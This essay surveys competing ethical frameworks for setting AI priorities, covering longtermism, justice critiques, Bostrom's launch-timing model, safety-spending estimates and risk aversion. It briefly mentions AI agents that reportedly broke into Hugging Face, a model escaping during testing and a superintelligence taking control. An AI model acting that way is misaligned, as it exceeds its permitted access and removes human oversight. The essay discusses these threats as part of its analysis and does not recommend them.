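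Other critics examine how companies benefit from talk of AGI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how firms such as OpenAI revived the term in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. Hong (2024) argues that people who fear AGI and people who welcome it both treat today's systems as a direct route to it, which helps justify leaving power with the researchers and executives who already hold it. His doubts about that route look weaker after two more years of progress, but his point about power does not depend on them, because a company with a truly powerful system would have an even stronger claim to special treatment.

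### What does a total leave out?

Crary's deeper objection is to adding up welfare from a detached point of view. She argues that people who do this cannot properly see injustice, which depends on history and on relationships between groups. Suppose a storm and a police force each take 1,000 years of healthy life from a town, the police by using face recognition to stop a minority from organizing. The totals are equal, but the minority has a complaint against the police, may be owed reparations, and will probably suffer again unless the police change.

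Power can also be objectionable when nobody uses it. If a benefits agency can cut off any claimant by algorithm without having to explain why, all its claimants are at its mercy, even in a year when it makes few mistakes and a count of lost income would show almost no harm.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel made an early version of this criticism in the Boston Review in 2015. His 2017 review, *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, considers whether the movement neglects equality, urgency and rights, whether its methods are biased, and whether it can change whole systems. Crary cites Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer's reply that nothing in principle prevents effective altruists from assessing social movements or using the qualitative methods of sociology. She rejects this reply because she thinks effective altruists' detached method itself conceals what those movements fight against.

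Her strongest claim, that the method can never detect structural injustice, is hard to accept. A consequentialist can predict that an abusive institution will go on hurting people and can count freedom from arbitrary power as part of a good outcome. But adding up benefits and harms leaves out the idea that a particular wrongdoer owes a particular victim a remedy.

Sebo and Singer's answer also creates a difficulty for AI funders. Campaigns against police surveillance usually can't point to trials, as bednet charities can, which might excuse a cautious donor for ignoring them but not one who practises hits-based giving and funds research on superintelligence. Someone willing to guess whether $1 billion removes 1 per cent of the risk from AI can also guess what a tenants' union or a privacy lawsuit would achieve. If such funders rarely support these campaigns, the explanation must be their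 estimates of the stakes, the interests of donors or the backgrounds of staff, because they fund superintelligence research despite a similar lack of measurements.

Critics also object that the focus on extinction makes other disasters look small. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, in The Good Robot's *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, fault the field for assuming that genocides matter less than extinction. Crary similarly objects that longtermists rank climate change below AI because it is unlikely to kill everyone, although it is already killing people and hits racialized and Indigenous groups hardest. A person can also accept aggregation and still reject the priority given to extinction. Singer, a utilitarian, warned in a passage quoted by Torres that the lens of existential risk can shrink current problems "to almost nothing". He thinks that helping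 people out of poverty and into education is about as likely as anything else to improve the long-term future.

### Relational and decolonial ethics

Some researchers offer an alternative to adding up welfare. In *Algorithmic Injustice* (2021), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane proposes a relational ethics, which treats people as formed by their relationships rather than as separate containers of welfare. She argues that most proposed remedies for unfair algorithms are technical and don't focus on the communities that suffer most. She would start with those communities and try to understand why a pattern exists before using it to predict anyone's behaviour. For example, if a child-welfare system flagged poor families too often, a researcher taking this approach might ask why the state watches them so closely before trying to adjust the score.

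Wang connects this way of thinking to the question "safety for whom?" He draws on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who suggests that writing about AI tends to assume a universal person with no sex, class or country. At Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, US vice-president Kamala Harris asked of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, "is that not existential for her?" Longtermists can fairly reply that extinction is universal, but the measures governments take against it affect people unequally, since some will work under closer surveillance or lose access to useful systems.

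In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac argue that relationships formed under colonialism survive in the way companies build and sell AI. Firms hire low-paid workers in poorer countries to label data and test systems on people with weak legal protection, while rich countries write most of the rules. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, so this critique also came from within a leading lab. *Decolonial AI* recommends that powerful institutions learn from people at the margins instead of only teaching them.

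These approaches would direct money to outside audits of systems already in use, better pay and conditions for data workers, and legal rights that let people and communities refuse to supply data. They would also give people some control over whether an agency uses a system on them. Wang adds stronger employment law and bans on unacceptable uses. A workshop report from Stanford Ethics in Society notes that much AI safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, which often know how a system fails in practice.

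This kind of control is harder to apply to the most powerful models. A city can consult the families affected by one welfare program, but a general-purpose model may affect hundreds of millions of people who disagree with each other. Control over deployment may also come too late, because a dangerous model could escape during testing, before its public release. Alignment research addresses that danger better, but if it succeeds, the developer gets a more obedient system and people outside the company still have no say in what it does.

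### How far apart are the two sides?

Prunkl and Whittlestone try to weaken the opposition between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns by replacing those labels, which they think combine several separate choices. They ask how advanced the AI systems are, how far into the future the effects reach, how certain those effects are and how extreme they might be. The next table applies these four dimensions to example research questions.

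| Research question | AI systems | Reach of effects | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this hiring tool reject too many women? | Today's | Immediate | High | Moderate |
| Will automated welfare decisions entrench inequality for generations? | Today's | Long-term | Low | High |
| Could the next generation of AI agents shut down a power grid? | More advanced | Immediate | Medium | High |
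| Could a superintelligence take control permanently? | Far more advanced | Long-term | Low | Extreme |

The questions in the middle two rows belong to neither camp. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect them, especially the questions of how today's systems might cause lasting injustice or change what people expect of privacy. Their scheme also makes arguments easier to follow. For example, the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His point was about certainty, so replying that the stakes are enormous doesn't answer it, because that is a point about extremity.

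Bristow and colleagues identify two disagreements that better labels do not remove. First, alignment researchers think people will eventually build agents they cannot control, while ethics researchers tend to consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Second, the safety agenda's values are mainly utilitarian, whereas the ethics agenda gives priority to equality or to the worst off. The first disagreement should narrow as evidence arrives, but that evidence will not settle the second. Uncontrolled agents have become harder to dismiss since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

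Even so, both sides blame many AI harms on competition between companies and weak accountability, and both support many of the same rules. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* proposes projects based on this overlap. The Vatican's position suggests that people can hold both concerns without adding up welfare. Its January 2025 note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, criticizes the concentration of power in a few companies and also says that the danger of AI weapons threatening humanity's survival demands serious attention. The Catholic Church formally rejects consequentialism, so its concern about survival must have another basis. The note does not say how a donor should divide money between the two problems.

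The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh tries to join the two sides in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative version, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses gradually weaken markets, democratic institutions and people's trust in each other. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes a permanent collapse.

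An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a severe shock, such as a war or a financial crash, has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. If society fails to recover from one such shock in 1,000, the chance of permanent collapse within a century is about 0.2 per cent. If AI weakens institutions so badly that society fails to recover from one shock in 20, the chance rises to about 9.5 per cent. That increase is far larger than Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of the risk from superintelligence, which is 0.1 per cent. Longtermists who believed these numbers would have to take disinformation and unemployment very seriously, even if their ethical views stayed the same.

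Nobody has measured the real numbers, and Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. The collapse must also be permanent, a demanding condition, since Parfit thought that people could rebuild even after a war that killed 99 per cent of them. The hypothesis would also give some present harms priority over others. Large-scale disinformation might weaken a democracy, but a lender could overcharge a small minority for decades without bringing society any closer to collapse. Birhane would still want researchers to start with the people in that minority.

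## Which priorities change when the ethical assumptions change

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis would change longtermists' priorities by changing their forecasts. Philosophers and economists have also built models in which the forecasts stay fixed and only the values change. Bostrom, who did more than almost anyone to make extinction the top priority, has worked out that people who care only about those alive today may have reason to build superintelligence soon, even at a high risk of killing everyone.

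### Bostrom against Bostrom

Bostrom's 2003 argument that safety matters far more than speed depends on counting all possible future people. He gave a less clear answer for people with a person-affecting view. On that view, if nobody alive today will live to see humanity settle the stars, extinction is bad because it would cut about 40 years from each existing life. He thought that made preventing it very important, but not overwhelmingly more important than ending poverty or disease. If new technology might keep some people alive long enough to see that settlement, speed matters too, because anyone who dies of old age first misses the benefits.

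Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds a model of this person-affecting view. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with a fatal heart condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. If a launch goes well, medicine improves so much that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

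(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 per cent. The limit depends heavily on how much medicine improves. If people could expect 60 years instead of 1,400, it would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk, although some of them die during the wait. His formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

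(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The table shows what this means if the risk starts at 50 per cent.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | none | 50 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 9 years | 32 per cent |
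| 20 per cent | 7 years | 10 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 4 years | 3 per cent |

Waiting achieves little if safety research progresses very slowly, and a long wait is unnecessary if it progresses very quickly. When the risk is already low, reducing it by another percentage point justifies a delay of about five months, compared with 10 million years in Bostrom's earlier calculation.

Both calculations add up expected benefits across people, and the main ethical difference is whom they include. Someone who stops counting future generations but still adds up benefits this way may therefore become far less cautious about AI. Critics who want developers to slow down can't assume that rejecting longtermism will help their case.

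### Discounting and the worst off

Bostrom also tests how other values affect the best launch date. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year. Discounting future years of life by 3 per cent a year lengthens the best wait from 9 years to about 15, because the extra centuries count for much less while an early death still counts almost in full. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to about 6 years. Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Allowing for this caution lengthens the waits again, though Bostrom finds it doesn't radically change the results.

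The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Researchers can probably learn much more from testing a finished system than from guessing what it will be like. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is therefore to build the system quickly and then wait for months or a few years before releasing it widely.

Prioritarians think a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom argues that they should generally want an earlier launch of advanced AI, because people who are old, sick or poor tend to have less to lose if the launch goes wrong, and many of them cannot wait for a safer one.

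Bostrom considers an exception, the "full cup" view, on which people need about 70 years for a full life and gain little from living longer. On that view the young have the most to lose, and the best date moves significantly later. He rejects it because he thinks old age seems less valuable mainly when it brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

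The prioritarian case for speed also depends on who gets the new medicine. Bostrom's model gives it to everyone who survives the launch, and he sets aside which countries or investors would gain most. If rich people received treatment decades before poor people, the poor would share the risk immediately but wait decades longer for the benefit.

### Who agreed to the operation?

Patients normally consent to surgery, and the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population, though he doesn't ask for everyone's agreement. Some believers in rights would want more, since a majority could still risk the lives of everyone who voted no.

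Häggström also complains that the model ignores what people want. He expects that the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. This guess is hard to dismiss, because many people care about their grandchildren's world as well as their own survival. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives. He thinks its effects roughly cancel out because the young also care about the old, but his calculation includes only relatives who are already alive.

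Another objection is that the simple inequality ignores how harm is distributed among people. Bostrom notes that the extinction risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Read that way, the inequality treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have children.

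Bostrom can answer that the inequality specifies only the conditions under which average life expectancy rises, not what anyone may do. He says his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire, such as moving AI development into secret military projects. Häggström replies that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leave consideration of future people for later work.

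Self-interest doesn't always favour speed either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models rival states pursuing their own interests, for which a pause becomes the best choice once the risk of catastrophe passes a threshold. In *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) extends an earlier economic model and finds that the case for accepting high risks weakens if the economy can grow without advanced AI. Similarly, Bostrom says that if effective anti-ageing treatment arrived without advanced AI, people could reasonably wait much longer for the technology.

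### What present people would pay for safety

The total and person-affecting views disagree more about speed than about spending on safety. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing disasters even if future generations don't matter. They rely mainly on Ord's estimates, which imply about a 1.85 per cent chance that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI will kill at least 5 billion people in the next decade. They propose measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade and judge that these would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

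That cut would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. US officials value a life saved by what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. At the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, $7 million, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it by 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans who are already alive, so the measures are worth their cost on purely selfish grounds.

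The weakest step is the estimate of how much the measures would reduce risk, a judgement that nobody can check. On these figures, the benefit to living Americans would be less than the cost if the measures reduced risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 is more realistic. With that estimate and less cautious values for the other numbers, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

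AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion, and pandemic measures would get about 30 times as much. Coefficient Giving emphasizes AI instead, and expects to commit over six times as much to technical AI safety and related work this year as it had committed to biosecurity by September. This difference need not come from ethics, because vaccines and a national network for detecting pathogens cost far more than research salaries, and governments can pay for things that philanthropists can't.

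A donor who cares equally about everyone alive would reach a different conclusion from a government that counts only its citizens. If the $400 billion package cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, or one for every $80,000. Bednets save one for about $4,000, although nobody could spend $400 billion on them at that price. At 5 billion deaths per catastrophe, the package would have to cut risk by 2 percentage points to match the cost-effectiveness of bednets, which is more than the total risk that Shulman and Thornley estimate. The $10 billion for AI would need to cut it by only 0.05 points. A person-affecting donor might therefore fund AI safety and bednets and leave the more expensive measures to governments.

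Shulman and Thornley think longtermism adds relatively little to a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Its main additions are goods such as refuges, where a few people would live cut off from the world so they could rebuild civilization after a disaster. A government that put future generations above everything else might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it. Shulman and Thornley therefore want longtermists to support cost-benefit analysis in politics, and they expect it to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would. Contractualists may still object, because cost-benefit analysis adds up very small reductions in millions of people's risk.

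### How much should a selfish country spend?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), begins with COVID-19. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of its national income to deal with a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year.

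In Jones's model, a selfish person decides how much to spend on reducing a one-time extinction risk ten years from now. The main version puts that risk at 1 per cent. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's national income would remove a quarter. Even so, the best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year for ten years. Caring about one future generation, equal in size to the present population, raises this to 29.5 per cent.

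Jones knows that his inputs are uncertain, so he ran 10 million simulations with different values for each set of assumptions.

| Whom the model counts | Range of possible extinction risk | Average best spending, share of national income | Simulations in which the best spending is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 0 to 2 per cent | 8.1 per cent | 33.1 per cent |
| People alive now and one future generation | 0 to 2 per cent | 18.4 per cent | 15.0 per cent |
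| People alive now | 0 to 10 per cent | 20.7 per cent | 12.8 per cent |

Counting another generation's welfare and assuming a higher risk have very similar effects on how much to spend. Even 1 per cent of US national income is about $280 billion, hundreds of times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to its AI programme this year.

Under Jones's other main assumptions, a selfish person should spend nothing on reducing extinction risk if that risk is 0.1 per cent, because the money would remove too little of it. Greaves and MacAskill can still recommend AI safety at that level of risk because they count future lives. At Ord's estimate of one in ten, people who care only about themselves have ample reason to pay to reduce the risk.

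### Donors who dislike risk

So far, most of these calculations have been risk-neutral. Laura Duffy's Rethink Priorities report *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* tests what happens when donors are risk-averse. Some people especially want to avoid terrible outcomes for the world. Others worry more about wasting their money or doing harm, and others distrust any project whose odds are unknown.

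Duffy compared several hypothetical and real uses of $1,000. The scores below are powers of ten, so 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit. A negative score means the donor should prefer to do nothing. The scales differ between columns, so only scores in the same column are directly comparable.

| Project | Risk-neutral | Avoids terrible outcomes | Avoids wasted or harmful spending | Distrusts unclear odds |
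|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky project against existential risk | 5 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Conservative project against existential risk | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bednets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effects of the two existential risk projects last 10,000 to 100,000 years. The risky one would do more good on average but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. A donor who distrusts unclear odds should drop it and keep the conservative one. In AI, such a donor might still fund work on the same risks but move money from research that could also make systems more capable to helping companies protect their models from theft.

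Donors who are even moderately averse to wasting money should reject all the existential risk projects that Duffy modelled. Suppose a donor can save ten people for certain or take a chance of saving 1,000. A risk-neutral donor takes the gamble if the chance of success is above 1 per cent. A donor who requires at least 3 per cent should fund none of the modelled projects. The results cover existential risk in general, and many of the inputs are guesses, so they are better evidence about the effects of different attitudes to risk than about the true value of any project.

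Fear of terrible outcomes can make preventing extinction seem less urgent, though it usually has the opposite effect. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, discusses an argument that people should be cautious when they choose on behalf of future generations. Humanity's survival also carries large risks because the future might contain a great deal of misery, so a cautious person could see less value in preventing extinction.

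### When a donor isn't sure which view is right

Many donors give some credence to several moral views. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* (2024) represents each view as a group of delegates, with more seats for the views the donor finds more plausible. The delegates then divide a budget among hypothetical projects.

The group filled one such parliament using its 2019 survey of effective altruists, in which 67 per cent of respondents identified most with utilitarianism. About a quarter of these utilitarians leaned towards a negative version, which values preventing suffering but not creating pleasure. The parliament's decisions depended heavily on the voting rule.

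| Rule for reaching a decision | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| Follow the most plausible view | Mainly global catastrophic risks |
| Maximize average value across the views | AI and shrimp welfare |
| Rank the options and eliminate the least popular | Shrimp welfare |
| Fund what most views can approve of | Several causes |
| Give each view its own share of the budget | The widest spread of causes |

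A moral parliament made up mostly of utilitarians does not have to put AI first, because the result depends on how it combines their views. If it averages value across the views, a single view on which the stakes are enormous can decide the result, but not if each view controls its own share of the resources. Coefficient Giving's division of money among worldviews most resembles giving each view its own share, which may have protected global health funding from being outweighed by very large estimates of the value of the future.

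Some views are hard to express in this form. The tool's Kantian delegates give full weight to humans and none to animals, and they score outcomes for justice and equity. But a Kantian normally asks which acts are permissible, and Rethink Priorities acknowledges that real Kantians might behave quite differently in a parliament.

The tool also shows how much the results depend on factual assumptions. The Cassandra Fund, an invented project, warns the public about existential threats to get safety laws passed. If its assumed benefits are ten times as large, many more of the views strongly favour it. Delegates who care only about people alive today don't change their minds, because all the added value lies in the future.

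### Preventing suffering or improving the future

Suffering-focused views give special weight to preventing misery. People who hold them can be longtermists, as Shulman and Thornley note, but they may care more about what the future contains than about whether humanity survives. A painless extinction would worry them less than a galaxy full of conscious programs that its rulers could torment. The most extreme version, negative utilitarianism, implies that painless extinction would be no loss, which most people regard as a good reason to reject it. Milder versions treat extinction as very bad and extreme suffering as worse.

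This view would move money from preventing extinction towards finding out whether AI systems can suffer. It would also support work to stop cruel dictators from gaining control of AI and AI systems from threatening one another. The case for ordinary alignment research is less certain. Making an AI obey its developer may prevent a takeover, but the AI would also obey a developer who did not care about the welfare of digital minds.

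In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill makes a more optimistic case for improving the future. He thinks humanity has a better than 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, but expects a surviving civilization to achieve less than 10 per cent of the value it could. Taking these figures as exactly 80 and 10 per cent, removing all risk to survival would add 2 per cent of the best future's value (20% × 10%), while making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 72 per cent (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much. Raising the share of value that survivors achieve from 10 to 12.5 per cent would add as much as removing all risk to survival.

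The result depends on how good the future will be by default. If survivors would achieve 90 per cent of what is possible, survival becomes the larger problem by a factor of more than two. MacAskill also admits that nobody knows how to improve the distant future reliably, so he claims only that the two problems deserve roughly similar priority.

MacAskill's list of neglected work in Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* includes preventing an AI-enabled autocracy, governing projects to build superintelligence, deciding what character AI should have, and developing rights for AI systems. Longtermism can therefore support very different grants from the four Coefficient Giving publicized in 2026, which went mainly to misalignment research. Like the case for preventing extinction, his argument compares how much value different futures contain but doesn't require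 consequentialism.

### Comparing the priorities

The next table holds the facts fixed by assuming that everyone accepts Ord's one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from AI, expects any such catastrophe within their own lifetimes, and thinks large programmes could remove part of the risk. "S" marks a judgement that rests on a source already discussed, and "I" marks an inference from the ethical view's principles.

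| View | Misalignment | Misuse | Concentrated power | Jobs and inequality | Discrimination | AI welfare | Pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | High (S) | High (S) | High (S) | Low (I) | Low (I) | High (S) | Slow, if this adds safety (S) |
| Person-affecting | High (S) | High (S) | High (I) | Medium (I) | Medium (I) | Low (I) | Fast, then a short pause (S) |
| Prioritarian | High (I) | High (I) | High (I) | High (I) | High (I) | High if AI can suffer (I) | Usually faster still (S) |
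| Contractualist | High for large cuts in each person's risk (S) | High for large cuts in each person's risk (I) | High (I) | Medium (I) | High (I) | High if AI can have complaints (I) | Depends on who gains and loses most (I) |
| Rights-based | High (I) | High (I) | High (I) | Medium (I) | High (I) | High if AI has rights (I) | Wait for consent (S) |
| Justice-focused | Medium (I) | High (S) | High (S) | High (S) | High (S) | Low (I) | Under public control (S) |
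| Suffering-focused | High if AI could cause mass suffering (I) | Medium (I) | High (I) | Medium (I) | Medium (I) | High (S) | Slow (I) |

Only 17 of the 49 judgements rest on a source. Philosophers have worked out what the total view implies for AI in great detail, but have done much less for its rivals. The contractualist row has some support. For example, *Rethink's CURVE Sequence* summarizes Bob Fischer's argument that contractualists should choose the surest global health work over reducing existential risk. The table's high forecast is more favourable to AI safety than the small changes in risk that contractualists usually discuss.

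The justice-focused entry for misalignment is also higher than many critics would make it. These critics often rank misalignment low because they doubt that AI will escape human control, but the table sets the chance of catastrophe at one in ten. Someone who puts the worst off first has little reason to ignore a risk that large, though they may still object to leaving AI companies in charge of preventing it.

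The views differ most on how fast to develop AI. Counting future people favours long delays, while counting only present people can favour moving quickly, and giving extra weight to the old and sick can strengthen the case for speed. Someone who believes in rights might reject both calculations until the public has agreed to the risk. The priority given to discrimination also changes a lot, from low on the total view to high on four of the others, because the total view gives no extra weight to unfairness or to a victim's particular complaint.

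Preventing concentrated power is the only priority rated unconditionally high in every row. Longtermists fear a dictatorship that lasts for millions of years, and justice-focused critics object to companies and agencies that already escape control. Both have reason to support outside scrutiny of AI developers and legal limits on who can command the most powerful systems. However, five of the seven judgements in that column are inferences, and none of them shows that this work does more good per dollar than the alternatives.

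Work against misuse and misalignment also remains a priority in every row, but under contractualism a programme must be large enough to make a real difference to each person's risk. A treaty or a reliable testing system could do this, while a small grant for speculative research probably could not. Methods that only make AI more obedient could increase the power of whoever controls it. The safest choice for a donor who is unsure about ethics is therefore work that reduces both misuse and misalignment, such as independent tests that a developer must pass before releasing a powerful system.
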